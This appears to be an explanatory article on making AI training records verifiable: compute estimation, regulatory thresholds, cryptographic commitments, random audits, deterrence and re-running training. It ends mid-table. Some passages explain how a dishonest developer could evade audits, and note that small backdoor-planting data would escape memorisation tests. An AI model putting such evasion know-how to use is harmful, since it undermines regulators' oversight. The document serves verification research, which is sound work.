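# Verifiable records of AI training and outputs, and why existing records go unchecked

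## What the records are and who relies on them

AI developers keep records of how they train their models and what the models produce afterwards. Some of these records now carry legal weight, and proposed international agreements on AI would rely on them more. A record is verifiable if someone other than the party that wrote it can check it. Few of these records are currently verifiable, so the regulators, customers and foreign governments that depend on them usually have to take the developer's word. Even when a good record exists, the people who need it often don't check it.

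A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, its weights (or parameters), and a program that uses them to continue a piece of text. Training sets the weights. The program takes a batch of text divided into tokens (words and fragments of words), predicts each token from the ones before it, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. For a large model, this cycle repeats about a million times, on thousands of specialised chips, over weeks or months. Inference is using the finished weights to answer requests. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that engineers save at one point in training, mainly so that they don't lose the whole run if it crashes.

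Two more terms, prover and verifier, come from cryptography. The prover is the party whose work is in question, usually the developer or the operator of a data centre. The verifier is the party that checks the prover's claims, such as a regulator, an auditor, a customer or a rival state. Both use hashes, which are short fingerprints of files. Anyone who has a file can compute its hash quickly, any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can work out the contents from the hash. A prover who publishes the hash of a checkpoint (a commitment) cannot later substitute another checkpoint undetected. However, the hash does not show the verifier how the checkpoint was produced.

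Verifiers differ in what they want to find out. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) gives examples: a user wants to know whether a translation service keeps sensitive documents private, a regulator wants to trace the steps that led to a self-driving car's accident, and a developer wants to know that its competitors are not cutting corners. The stakes are higher between states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that governments may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot tell whether others keep to the same limits.

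Much of this work starts from computing power, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* explains why. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but chips are physical objects in large buildings, and their operations can be counted. One company, TSMC, also makes roughly 90 per cent of the most advanced chips.

### What developers already keep

Developers do not need new technology to produce a paper trail. Brundage and colleagues noted in 2020 that they could already supply code changes, logs of training runs and all of a model's outputs. What AI lacked was a standard for which of these to keep and in what form, of the kind that governs flight recorders in commercial aircraft. The main records today are these:

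| Record | Contents | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job-scheduler log | Which job ran on which chips, and when | Chip-hours per job | What the job computed |
| Checkpoints | The weights at intervals during training | How the model changed, and points from which to repeat a stretch of the run | Which data changed it |
| Data manifest | The training files, their sizes and often their hashes | What the developer says went into the model | Whether anything else went in |
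| Power readings | Electricity use over time | That the chips were busy, and in what rhythm | Which model they were working on |
| Request and response logs | Prompts, answers, times, accounts, model version | What users asked for and received | Whether the named model wrote the answer |
| Agent transcripts | The messages, commands and results of a task that a model carried out with software tools | What the model did, step by step | Effects outside the logged environment |

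Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, shows how detailed these records can be. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company's technical report, a scheduler called MAST assigned the jobs, and the system regularly saved the state of each chip for recovery and debugging. Over one 54-day period, the engineers counted 466 interruptions, 47 of them planned. They sorted the other 419 by cause, including 148 faulty chips, 35 faults in network switches or cables, and six cases of silent data corruption, in which hardware returns wrong results without raising an error. A separate tool recorded every communication between chips and how long it took.

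Meta's engineers kept all this to keep the run going, and what survives reflects that purpose. The communication recorder wrote to a ring buffer, in which new entries overwrite the oldest. Checkpoints take up a lot of space. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, puts one copy of the weights of a model this size at about 810 gigabytes, so a hundred consecutive copies take 81 terabytes. Meta also changed the data during the run. It raised the share of non-English text, added more mathematics, brought in newer web pages towards the end and cut back material that turned out to be poor. A manifest that gives only the final proportions (about half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17 per cent code, 8 per cent multilingual text) is not enough to repeat the run, because a verifier also needs the order of the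 data.

Power readings cost almost nothing to collect. When tens of thousands of chips pause together to save a checkpoint or wait for one another, a data centre's consumption can swing by tens of megawatts, enough for Meta to worry about the grid. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses this kind of synchronised pattern to distinguish training from inference. On simulated power data, with an operator who made no attempt to hide, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Though not a field result, this suggests that readings from an ordinary meter can reveal something about a computation without help from the people running it.

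### Estimating training compute in two ways

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format the chips use. Developers have no direct readout of the total, so they estimate it from either the model or the hardware.

Take the model first. Each weight accounts for about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction (one multiplication, one addition), and for about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it. With N weights and D tokens of training text, the total is therefore about 6 × N × D. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, calls this the standard approximation and applies it to fifteen models. Meta trained its model on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives

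6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

the figure that Meta itself reports.

Now the hardware. The run used up to 16,384 H100 chips. Their maker, NVIDIA, lists a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second for each chip in the number format that Meta used. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data, and Meta reports that its own reached between 38 and 43 per cent of peak. At 40 per cent, the cluster performs

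16,384 × 0.40 × (989 × 10^12) ≈ 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP per second,

and needs about 5.9 million seconds, or 68 days, to reach the same total.

The calculated 68 days on 16,384 chips come to about 26.7 million chip-hours. Meta's model card, as it appears in Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, lists 30.84 million for the 405-billion-parameter model, which is about 16 per cent more and equals 78 days on the full set of chips. Interruptions probably account for much of the difference. Meta says only that more than 90 per cent of the elapsed time was useful training. If the true share was close to 90 per cent, about 27.8 million of the recorded hours were useful training, which is within about 4 per cent of the calculation.

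The model-side figure is also approximate, because the rule of six leaves out part of the arithmetic by which the model relates tokens to one another. NVIDIA counts 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP per training sequence for this model. If a sequence is 8,192 tokens long, as in NVIDIA's worked example, the rule gives 1.99 × 10^16 FLOP, and using NVIDIA's count would raise the total for the run to about 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

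Agreement within 10 or 20 per cent is close enough to make a false claim harder to sustain. Suppose a developer with these same 30.84 million chip-hours in its scheduler log declared a training compute of only 10^25 FLOP. At full speed the chips could have performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations in that time, so the declaration implies that they ran at 9 per cent of peak. Poor engineering or long idle spells could explain that, but a verifier would have a specific discrepancy to ask about. To avoid the question, the developer would also have to falsify the scheduler log, the electricity bill and the checkpoint dates, and keep them all consistent. The same comparison reveals honest mistakes, because an error in counting tokens doesn't change the recorded chip-hours.

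This works only to the extent that the records are independent, and the two estimates above are less independent than they look. Engineers usually calculate "40 per cent of peak" by dividing the number of operations the model should need by the number the chips could have done in the time, so the hardware-side estimate already includes the model-side count. The only separate hardware inputs are the number of chips, the hours and the peak speed, which establish an upper limit more firmly than a total. All the records of the run also come from Meta. Their agreement is good evidence against error but weaker evidence against a prover determined to deceive, so a meter owned by someone else is worth having.

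A verifier also has to know what is being counted. Chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so a developer may declare 10^25 FLOP in good faith when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Some models also use only a small share of their weights for each token. Trinity Large, one of the models in the *UberWeb* comparison, has 400 billion weights, of which 13 billion are active at a time. The correct count uses the active weights, which with 17 trillion training tokens gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A verifier who knew only the model's total size would calculate 4.1 × 10^25, about thirty times too much.

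### The European threshold

An error of that size can move a model across a legal threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk, meaning roughly the potential for harm on a very large scale, if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B used almost four times that much. According to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a provider must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold and keep records of how it estimated its compute. An annex to the European Commission's guidelines (2025) describes both methods of estimation, under the names "hardware-based" and "architecture-based". Estimates must be accurate to within 30 per cent, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports,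 and both Llama estimates would pass. Near the threshold, though, an honest developer's estimate could be within that margin and still fall on the wrong side.

The bigger weakness is that the same company trains the model, estimates the compute used and decides whether it has to notify anyone. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues (June 2026) observe that enforcement relies on self-reporting because there is no technical means yet of checking a training run. They say the same of the American executive order that set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP until it was revoked in 2025. In *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, Aguirre and Millet (2024) expect competition and the experimental nature of the work to tempt developers to under-report how much training went into a model and how many unplanned changes it took to get a working product. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that self-reporting does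 not replace outside verification.

### What makes a record good, and what makes it matter

People who call a record trustworthy may mean that it is authentic, true or complete. A record is authentic if it comes from the party it names and nobody has altered it since. It is true if the events in it happened as described. It is complete if it leaves out nothing relevant. A record can easily have one of these properties without the others. For example, a developer can sign and hash a log of a training run that never took place, and the log will be authentic but false. Aguirre and Millet describe a subtler case, in which an auditor correctly certifies one model and the provider then deploys a different one. The certificate is authentic, and true of the model the auditor saw, but users cannot tell that it does not apply to the model they are using.

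Completeness is the hardest of the three to verify, because a verifier sees only what is in the record. Meta's cluster held 24,000 chips, of which the Llama run used at most about 16,000. Even a flawless log of that run does not show what the other 8,000 did. Baker and colleagues build their whole framework around this gap, separating the task of checking declared work, the jobs that an operator says its chips ran, from the task of showing that there was no undeclared work. The second task requires accounting for the rest of the chips in known data centres and then looking for undisclosed data centres. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives the test for a known site: the operations in all the verified jobs must add up to the site's total capacity.

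Even a record with all three properties has no effect unless someone uses it. The right person needs access, which may require a legal right as well as a password. That person then has to open the record, recognise that something is wrong and report it to someone who will act. A voter who casts a printed ballot without looking at it has access to the record but doesn't check it. People who do look may still miss a problem, since few could tell a plausible training log from an implausible one. Brundage and colleagues made a related point about software safeguards in general, that it matters who can scrutinise them in practice and that expertise is not widespread.

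The risk of failure also compounds across the five steps. If each step succeeds nine times out of ten, given that the one before it did, a record that shows a violation leads to action only 59 per cent of the time. At seven times out of ten, the figure is 17 per cent. These rates are invented, but they show how spending the whole budget on making the record harder to forge can still leave a low chance of action.

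## Fixing a record in advance and checking a random sample

A verifier can seldom check a whole training record. Repeating every step of a large run would take as much computation as the run itself, and few developers would hand over all their weights and data. Both problems shrink if the prover first fixes the whole record in a form that doesn't reveal its contents, and the verifier then inspects a few parts chosen at random.

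Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, apply this idea to fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) that a client pays an outside provider to carry out. Slightly simplified, their procedure runs as follows:

1. Before training, the two sides agree on the settings and on what each record must contain. One record covers one training step.
2. During training, the provider writes each record, adds a long random number called a salt, and hashes the two together. It keeps the records and the salts.
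3. At the end, the provider combines all the hashes into one and sends it to the auditor, along with the number of records. This is the commitment.
4. The auditor draws some record numbers at random and sends them as a challenge.
5. The provider opens those records. The auditor checks that they match the commitment, then repeats the computation to see whether they are true.

The salt is needed because a hash hides its contents only if nobody can guess them. If a record named one of fifty approved models without a salt, the verifier could hash all fifty names and see which one matched. A salt of 256 random bits makes such guessing infeasible. Salting and hashing took only 0.08 milliseconds per training step for a model with seven billion weights, and each step lasted about 3.5 seconds.

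In this scheme, the auditor sees the weights and training data that the provider opens, which rival governments would be unlikely to accept. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes putting the opened records in an isolated facility on the prover's own site and letting out only a verdict in an agreed format. A cryptographic proof about the sampled records might eventually replace the facility.

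### Proving one entry out of eight

Step 3 needs a way to combine many hashes so that the prover can later open one record without opening the rest. A Merkle tree does this by hashing the hashes in pairs until only one is left. Let h1 to h8 be the salted hashes of eight records, and let H(a, b) be the hash of a followed by b.

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Records | h1, h2, h3, h4, h5, h6, h7, h8 |
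| Pairs | h12 = H(h1, h2), h34 = H(h3, h4), h56 = H(h5, h6), h78 = H(h7, h8) |
| Fours | h1234 = H(h12, h34), h5678 = H(h56, h78) |
| Root | R = H(h1234, h5678) |

The prover publishes only the root, R. Suppose the verifier challenges record 3. The prover sends the record, its salt and the hashes h4, h12 and h5678. The verifier hashes the record with its salt to get h3, joins that to h4 to get h34, joins h12 to h34 to get h1234, and joins that to h5678. If the result equals R, record 3 was in the tree when the prover published the root. The prover doesn't have to reveal the other seven records.

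The prover cannot alter record 3 after publishing R, because that would change h3 and every hash above it, including R. The prover also cannot pass record 3 off as record 6, because the proof for record 6 uses h5, h78 and h1234, and the verifier joins them in a different order.

Doubling the number of entries in a record adds one hash to the proof, so a record with a million entries needs only 20 hashes. At 32 bytes per hash, each proof is 640 bytes, and the proofs for 3,200 challenges total about 2 megabytes. The records themselves make up most of the data, especially if they include checkpoints.

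### Why the draw comes last

If the verifier announced in advance which 3,200 of a million training steps it would check, the prover could perform those steps honestly and fabricate the other 996,800. The prover therefore has to commit to its record before it learns which steps will be checked. After committing, it can no longer change the record to suit the verifier's selection.

It also matters who chooses the sample, because a verifier with a free choice could pick the records most likely to contain trade secrets, and a prover who could predict the choice could again invent the records that won't be checked. The design by Xia and colleagues takes its randomness from a public beacon, a service that publishes fresh random numbers at regular intervals. The first number published after the commitment, mixed with a hash from the committed record, determines the sample.

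The prover can then cheat only by preparing many commitments and submitting one that draws a harmless sample. If an audit catches a false record 96 per cent of the time, about one attempt in 25 will escape detection, so a prover with unlimited retries will soon find one that does. To prevent this, the verifier has to accept only one commitment and decide beforehand which beacon number will select the sample. Xia and colleagues' prototype did not test this safeguard because it drew its random numbers locally.

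### False entries and missing entries

A commitment prevents later changes to a record but does not make the record true. To test their system, Xia and colleagues planted three violations in a fine-tuning run of 100 steps: a false error figure at step 19, a false figure for the size of the weight change at step 35, and an update at step 51 that the training program skipped. All three went into the commitment. The verifier drew ten steps and accepted the first seven it checked. It then reached step 35, where the recorded size of the change was zero but the recomputed size was about 0.085. The hash was valid throughout, so only the recomputation exposed the false entry.

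Missing entries are worse, because a record that the prover never wrote is not in the tree, so a random sample cannot include it. Cankaya therefore has devices on the data centre's network cables hash all passing traffic, instead of relying on the prover to do it.

### How many checks are enough

Suppose that a fraction p of the records is false, and that checking a false record always exposes it. One random check then misses with probability 1 − p. If the checks are independent, k of them all miss with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of catching at least one false record is

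1 − (1 − p)^k.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, give the example of a prover who misreports 0.1 per cent of its records and a verifier who makes 3,200 random checks. The probability that every check misses the false records is 0.999^3,200, or about 0.041, so the verifier catches the prover about 96 per cent of the time. The formula does not include the total number of records, so 3,200 checks work as well on a billion records as on ten million.

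The formula can also be solved for the number of checks needed to reach a chosen level of confidence. For 95 per cent confidence, that number is about 3 divided by p.

| Share of records that are false | Chance that 3,200 checks catch one | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Nearly 100% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 96% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 27% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.3% | About 3 million |

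The last row applies only to a record much longer than 3 million entries, such as a billion entries of which a thousand are false. If the record has exactly a million entries and one is false, a verifier who never checks the same entry twice has a chance of finding it equal to the share of entries checked, so 95 per cent confidence takes 950,000 checks. Random sampling still takes about 3 million checks in the first case, and it saves only 5 per cent of the work in the second.

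A small random sample of records would probably expose a large disguised training run. A data centre with 24,000 chips, the size of the cluster on which Meta trained Llama 3.1, would produce about 210 million records a year if it kept one per chip per hour. A run as large as Meta's, which used 30.84 million chip-hours, would account for 15 per cent of them. If the operator had disguised that run as something harmless, 19 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of hitting at least one of its records. For a run a tenth of the size, the same chance would require 203 checks. An operator that limited the disguised work to one record in 10,000 would have a good chance of escaping detection in 3,200 checks, but would get only about 21,000 chip-hours a year, roughly a fifteen-hundredth of what the Llama run used. If it disguised that share of its work every month and faced 3,200 checks every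 month, the chance of detection within a year would be 98 per cent.

A random sample will probably miss a single forbidden output, since a model may answer hundreds of millions of requests. Yet one answer, such as instructions for a weapon, can do harm on its own. Cankaya considers the forbidden use of an approved model the hardest violation to detect. To find a single forbidden answer, a verifier has to screen every record automatically or have some reason to look in a particular place. The verifier can also rescreen old records as software improves, and a prover cannot easily anticipate what later software will detect.

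Choosing which steps to check can also make ordinary audits faster, though not reliably. In the 100-step test above, a uniform draw of ten steps would have included at least one of the three planted violations 27 per cent of the time. Xia and colleagues directed most of their checks to the steps whose reported figures looked most unusual. When the violation was a learning rate (the setting that controls how far each step moves the weights) four times too high, this cut audit time by 49 per cent in one case and 67 per cent in another. When the violation was skipped updates, which left little trace in the figures, the audit took 38 per cent longer than with a uniform draw. These calculations relied on knowing where the violations were, so a real auditor should expect smaller savings.

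The formula's other assumption, that a check always exposes a false record, holds best when the verifier can repeat a computation bit for bit. Otherwise the verifier must decide how similar two results have to be to count as a match. Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, tested such a check on a language model's answers, which vary from one run to the next. With a fixed similarity threshold, the check accepted 44 of 45 honest repetitions and rejected 104 of 105 answers to different questions, but it also accepted 27 of 29 fabricated answers to the same question. Running the model more times on the same question did not help, because the fabricated answers were similar enough to pass the threshold.

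If a check exposes a false record only with probability d, the p in the formula becomes p × d. At Alimoğlu's rate of 2 in 29, the chance of detection from 3,200 checks drops from 96 per cent to about 20 per cent. Even that is probably too high, because a prover who knew the threshold could keep all its fabrications within it.

### When cheating pays

The chance of detection needed depends on how much the prover minds being caught. Cryptographers had long designed for two kinds of opponent. A semi-honest one follows the rules but tries to learn secrets from what it sees, and a malicious one will do anything. Protection against semi-honest opponents takes little computation but is weak, and protecting against malicious ones is often too slow to be practical. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) proposed an intermediate kind of opponent, who is willing to cheat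 but does not want to be caught. They thought this described many companies and governments, which cannot risk the embarrassment.

Their definition uses a deterrence factor ε between 0 and 1. If an opponent cheats successfully with probability q, the honest parties must detect it with probability at least ε × q. The q is needed because nobody can catch a party cheating more often than it cheats. Accepting an ε below 1 saves a lot of work. In one of their protocols, one party prepares several encrypted versions of a computation, and the other opens all but one to check them. Three versions are enough for ε = 1/2 and ten for about 9/10, provided a second security setting is raised along with the number of versions.

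Aumann and Lindell allow for an opponent who weighs the risk against the benefit. Cankaya puts the resulting condition as an inequality. The threat of detection deters cheating when

chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain.

Xia and colleagues use a slightly different version, in which a cheat who is caught also loses the gain. In their model, an audit with a 5 per cent chance of detection deters cheating only if the penalty is more than 19 times the gain. With a 41 per cent chance of detection, a penalty of one and a half times the gain is enough.

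The chance of detection in these conditions depends partly on how likely the verifier is to issue any challenges. Suppose a developer would gain $100 million by cheating and lose $500 million if caught, and an audit, when it happens, catches the developer 96 per cent of the time. These figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them.

| Chance that the verifier audits | Overall chance of detection | Expected cost of cheating | Does cheating pay? |
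|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 96% | $480 million | No |
| 50% | 48% | $240 million | No |
| 20% | 19% | $96 million | Yes, barely |
| 0% | 0% | $0 | Yes, by the full $100 million |

Raising the penalty to $5 billion would change the third row but not the last. Better cryptography would not change the last row either, because even a perfect commitment deters no one if nobody challenges it. Deterrence depends on the developer's own estimate of the chance of an audit, and a developer that has gone three years without a challenge will probably put it low. Even a verifier who always audits may not deter cheating if the later steps fail. If a violation leads to action only 17 per cent of the time, as in the less favourable example of the previous section, the expected cost of cheating is $85 million, which is less than the developer gains from it.

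How much a cheater loses by being caught also depends on whether others believe the accusation. In the basic covert model, the party that detects the cheating cannot convince a judge. *Calling Out Cheaters* extends the model so that detection produces a certificate. The honest party can publish it without revealing its own data, and no one can forge one to frame someone else.

### Telling a fault from a lie

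Aumann and Lindell's definition requires that the honest parties announce cheating only when it has occurred. This requirement is harder to meet in a data centre, where a recomputed result may differ from the record because the prover lied, a chip flipped a bit, or the verifier's software has a bug. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem.

Innocent faults are common enough to matter. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google estimated silent data corruption, meaning hardware errors that raise no alarm, would affect the training of its Gemini models every week or two. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) adds that such errors can get past the error-correcting codes meant to catch them and go unnoticed for long periods.

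A verifier can rule out some explanations for a mismatch by repeating the computation on a second machine. A temporary fault is unlikely to produce the same error twice, so *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) computes the most vulnerable parts of a training step twice and compares short fingerprints of the results. If the verifier's two results differ, its equipment is at fault. If they match each other but not the record, the prover becomes more suspect, though the verifier's two machines may share a software bug.

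Testing the prover's machine may not show whether a wrong result came from a hardware fault or from cheating. Ma and colleagues obtained fifteen machines that a cloud company had withdrawn because they computed wrong results, and ran each one alongside a healthy machine on an identical task. In one experiment, three of the fifteen made no errors. On other machines, errors came in bursts, with long clean stretches between them. So a clean test does not show that the prover lied. Finding a faulty machine doesn't clear the prover either, because a dishonest prover could keep a few as an excuse.

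The pattern of mismatches may be more informative than any single mismatch. If isolated faults spoiled ten steps in a million, 3,200 random checks would have only about a 3 per cent chance of finding one. Several mismatches in one sample therefore suggest either a persistently faulty machine or cheating. Opening more records from the same machine, and from similar jobs on other machines, would help show which it is.

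Sometimes the prover produces no record. Alimoğlu points out that the challenger then cannot tell a refusal from a network failure or from a mistake of its own. Cankaya holds that a prover who cannot supply a record matching the commitment has failed the challenge. That seems right, because otherwise a prover could avoid detection by withholding any false record the verifier asked for. Honest provers can protect themselves by keeping copies.

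Cankaya warns that deterrence weakens if the prover can dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction, but that the agreement soon collapses under false accusations if the verifier treats every bug as a deliberate breach. The parties should therefore test the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical, and agree on a procedure for disclosing progressively more information until they can attribute a mismatch to either error or malice. Cankaya doesn't specify the procedure and asks for suggestions from people who have worked on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons inspections.

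Any such procedure will probably tolerate a few unexplained mismatches, which means the verifier needs to check more records. If 0.1 per cent of records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. But if the agreement excuses up to three mismatches per audit, the verifier needs to find at least four before it can investigate, and the chance of that is only 40 per cent. Raising it to 95 per cent takes about 7,750 checks.

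## Re-running parts of a training run

A random check exposes a false record only if the verifier can tell that it is false. The most direct way to test a training record is to repeat part of the training. The verifier loads the earlier of two successive checkpoints, trains it on the batches of data listed in the record, in the same order and with the same settings, and compares the result with the later checkpoint. If the developer made up the later checkpoint, or trained on other data in between, the result will usually differ from it.

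Repeating a few steps from a committed checkpoint, with committed data, costs less than repeating the whole run. It also gives a verifier a single right answer to compare with, apart from small rounding differences. *SciCheck* (2026) points out that complete runs provide no such answer, because two that start from different random weights end at different, equally valid models.

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned this into a protocol for commercial disputes, such as when a company wants to prove it trained a stolen model, or when a model's owner outsources training to machines it doesn't trust. The prover trains as usual but keeps a log of the starting weights, the order of the data, the settings, and checkpoints of the weights at intervals. The verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and repeats the training steps between them. A thief who has the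 finished model and the data, but not the log, would have to invent a believable training history that ends in those weights. Jia and colleagues calculate that doing this by working backwards from the finished model takes at least as much computation as training does.

Even an honest repetition rarely produces exactly the same weights, so the verifier needs a scale for judging the difference. A later version of the test divides the distance between the repeated and reported checkpoints by the average distance the two moved from their common start. If both moved 10 units and ended 0.2 apart, the error is 2 per cent, and the verifier accepts the reported checkpoint if that is below an agreed tolerance.

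Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, report that forged logs have passed early versions of such checks. Honest logs can fail because they leave something out. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an attempt to rebuild the training of DataDecide, a family of models that the research institute Ai2 had released with their checkpoints. The checkpoints came without the training settings, so the researchers had to recover these from Ai2's scripts and go back to an old version of the code.

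### Snapshots that the developer must explain

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adapted the idea to a harder opponent, a company or government that carried out the training itself. Such a prover knows the true log and may be willing to spend more than the original run cost in order to produce a false one. Shavit's scheme therefore starts from evidence on the chips:

1. At random moments, built-in software on each AI chip pauses it briefly and hashes the part of the model's weights in its memory. The timing is random so that the operator cannot swap in other weights beforehand.
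2. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.
3. For each hash, the developer supplies a training transcript, which consists of the settings, the data in order and the checkpoints that led to those weights.
4. The two sides repeat chosen stretches of the transcript on a computing cluster that both trust and that has no outside connection. They also check there whether the run obeyed the rules.

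The developer has to explain snapshots from small runs too, since an unexplained one might belong to a large run.

The number of inspections looks manageable for large runs. Suppose an operator owns 100,000 H100 chips and a rule forbids runs above roughly 10^25 FLOP. Shavit calculates that inspecting 771 chips a year gives a 90 per cent chance of detecting, within a month of its end, a run that reaches twice the limit. If the limit is thirteen times higher, 60 chips are enough. Covering ten million faster chips worldwide at the lower limit would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, that would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

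The weak points are steps 3 and 4. Shavit had no proven method for telling a true transcript from a well-made false one and left that as an open problem. The shared cluster may be as difficult, since *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order".

### Testing what the model has just memorised

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) looked for a way to detect false transcripts that needed little compute. A verifier could then test every stretch of a run and re-execute only the suspicious ones.

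Their test uses the fact that a model predicts a passage unusually well just after training on it, and that the effect then fades. They measure it as

memorisation = average error on held-out text − error on the passage,

where held-out text is text that the developer kept out of training. If the transcript is true, memorisation of each batch should on average peak at the checkpoint saved immediately after the model trained on it. The verifier only has to run the model on a sample of passages, which is much cheaper than training it.

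Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-weight GPT-2 on 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also used the published checkpoints of Pythia, a family of models whose makers released the exact order of the training data. The peak appeared in both GPT-2 and Pythia, and was clearer in a Pythia model with a billion weights than in one with 70 million. It seemed weaker near the end of training, when each step changes the weights less.

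The same measure can show whether a developer skipped some of the data it declared. A verifier sets a threshold for how much memorisation rises over a stretch of training, so that 10 per cent of held-out passages fall below it. If only 1 per cent of the passages the model trained on fall below the threshold, and the developer skipped half the declared passages, then about 5.5 per cent of the declared passages will fall below it (half of 1 per cent plus half of 10 per cent). Dividing 5.5 by 10 gives 0.55, an upper limit on the share skipped. In the GPT-2 experiments, this estimate consistently distinguished honestly reported stretches from falsified ones, including those where the developer had skipped only 5 per cent.

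| What the developer falsified | Memorisation test on 1% of the data | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Joined two runs and reported them as one | Memory of earlier data stops abruptly | A jump in the weights at the join |
| Skipped some of the declared data | Detects it and puts a ceiling on the amount | Repeating the stretch would confirm it |
| Trained on extra, undeclared data | Detects nothing | A jump in the weights if the extra data is concentrated; repeating the stretch exposes it |

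Extra data is the most worrying case in the table, because the verifier cannot test for passages it has never seen. When Choi and colleagues added 5 per cent computer code to the data for one stretch of GPT-2's training, the memorisation results did not change. Comparing the sizes of the weight changes pointed to the altered stretch, and retraining that stretch revealed the difference.

The new tests add about 1.3 per cent to the computation needed for the original training, not counting any stretches that are repeated. Choi and colleagues also tie the starting weights and the order of the data to a hash of the whole dataset. Changing a single bit of the data then changes both, which makes it much harder to design a false dataset that leads to the same model.

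The paper describes its strategies as "not provably robust". A modest amount of undeclared data in a few stretches of the run would go undetected, as would small additions such as a handful of copyrighted works or the examples that plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers). The tests are good at catching large lies about training data, which probably matter most to a regulator counting FLOP, but they offer little protection to a customer worried about sabotage.

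### Why honest repetitions differ

Catching smaller lies by re-execution requires a smaller tolerance, and rounding limits how small the tolerance can be. A computer stores each number to a fixed number of digits and rounds after every operation, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

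AI chips divide long sums among thousands of parallel units. How they divide the work depends on the number of units and the layout of memory, and timing can change the order in which the partial results arrive. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists other reasons results can differ. Some chips round once when they multiply and add, and others round twice. Some treat extremely small numbers as zero. Chips from different makers also produce different "random" numbers from the same seed, the starting value of a random-number generator.

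These differences spread quickly through a training run because each step starts from the weights the last one produced. In short tests for *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, two runs with the same starting model and seed had the same error for two steps and diverged at the third. Srivastava and colleagues fixed the software version, the seed and the available settings for repeatable arithmetic, and still got different models on three types of NVIDIA chip.

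Donaghy and colleagues distinguish two properties that people often confuse: whether a computation gives the same bits every time on one machine, and whether it gives the same bits on different kinds of chip. A computation can have the first property without the second. A verifier needs only the first if it has the same hardware as the prover, but it needs both if its chips are older or from another maker.

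If re-running the training doesn't reproduce the original result bit for bit, the verifier has to accept results within some tolerance, which a prover can exploit. Comparing the models' performance instead of their weights doesn't solve the problem. *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* (2026) compares two independently written training programs at 42 points during a run, but warns that two different models can have the same average error.

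### Getting identical bits

In Srivastava and colleagues' method, the prover and the auditor both compute with more digits than the model needs and round back after each operation. This usually removes the differences between chips. Occasionally a value lies so close to the halfway point that one chip rounds up and the other down, so the prover logs the direction of rounding and the auditor copies it where necessary.

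This gave identical weights on all three chip types, both for an image model with 23 million weights and for a 117-million-weight version of GPT-2. For GPT-2, the log took about 20 megabytes per training step, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for saving the model's weights at each step, as a strict version of Proof-of-Learning would require. The auditor needed only about 20 to 25 corrections per step, so nearly all of the log went unused, but nobody could predict which corrections would be needed. A dishonest prover could choose its rounding to steer the result, but only among models that the agreed data and settings could have produced.

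Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, get rid of the log by fixing the order of the arithmetic. In a matrix multiplication, each entry of the result is a separate sum. Their software, RepOps, computes many entries at once but adds up each one in the same order on every chip. This wastes some of the chip's capacity, and how much depends on the model and the hardware:

| Method | Task | Time compared with ordinary training |
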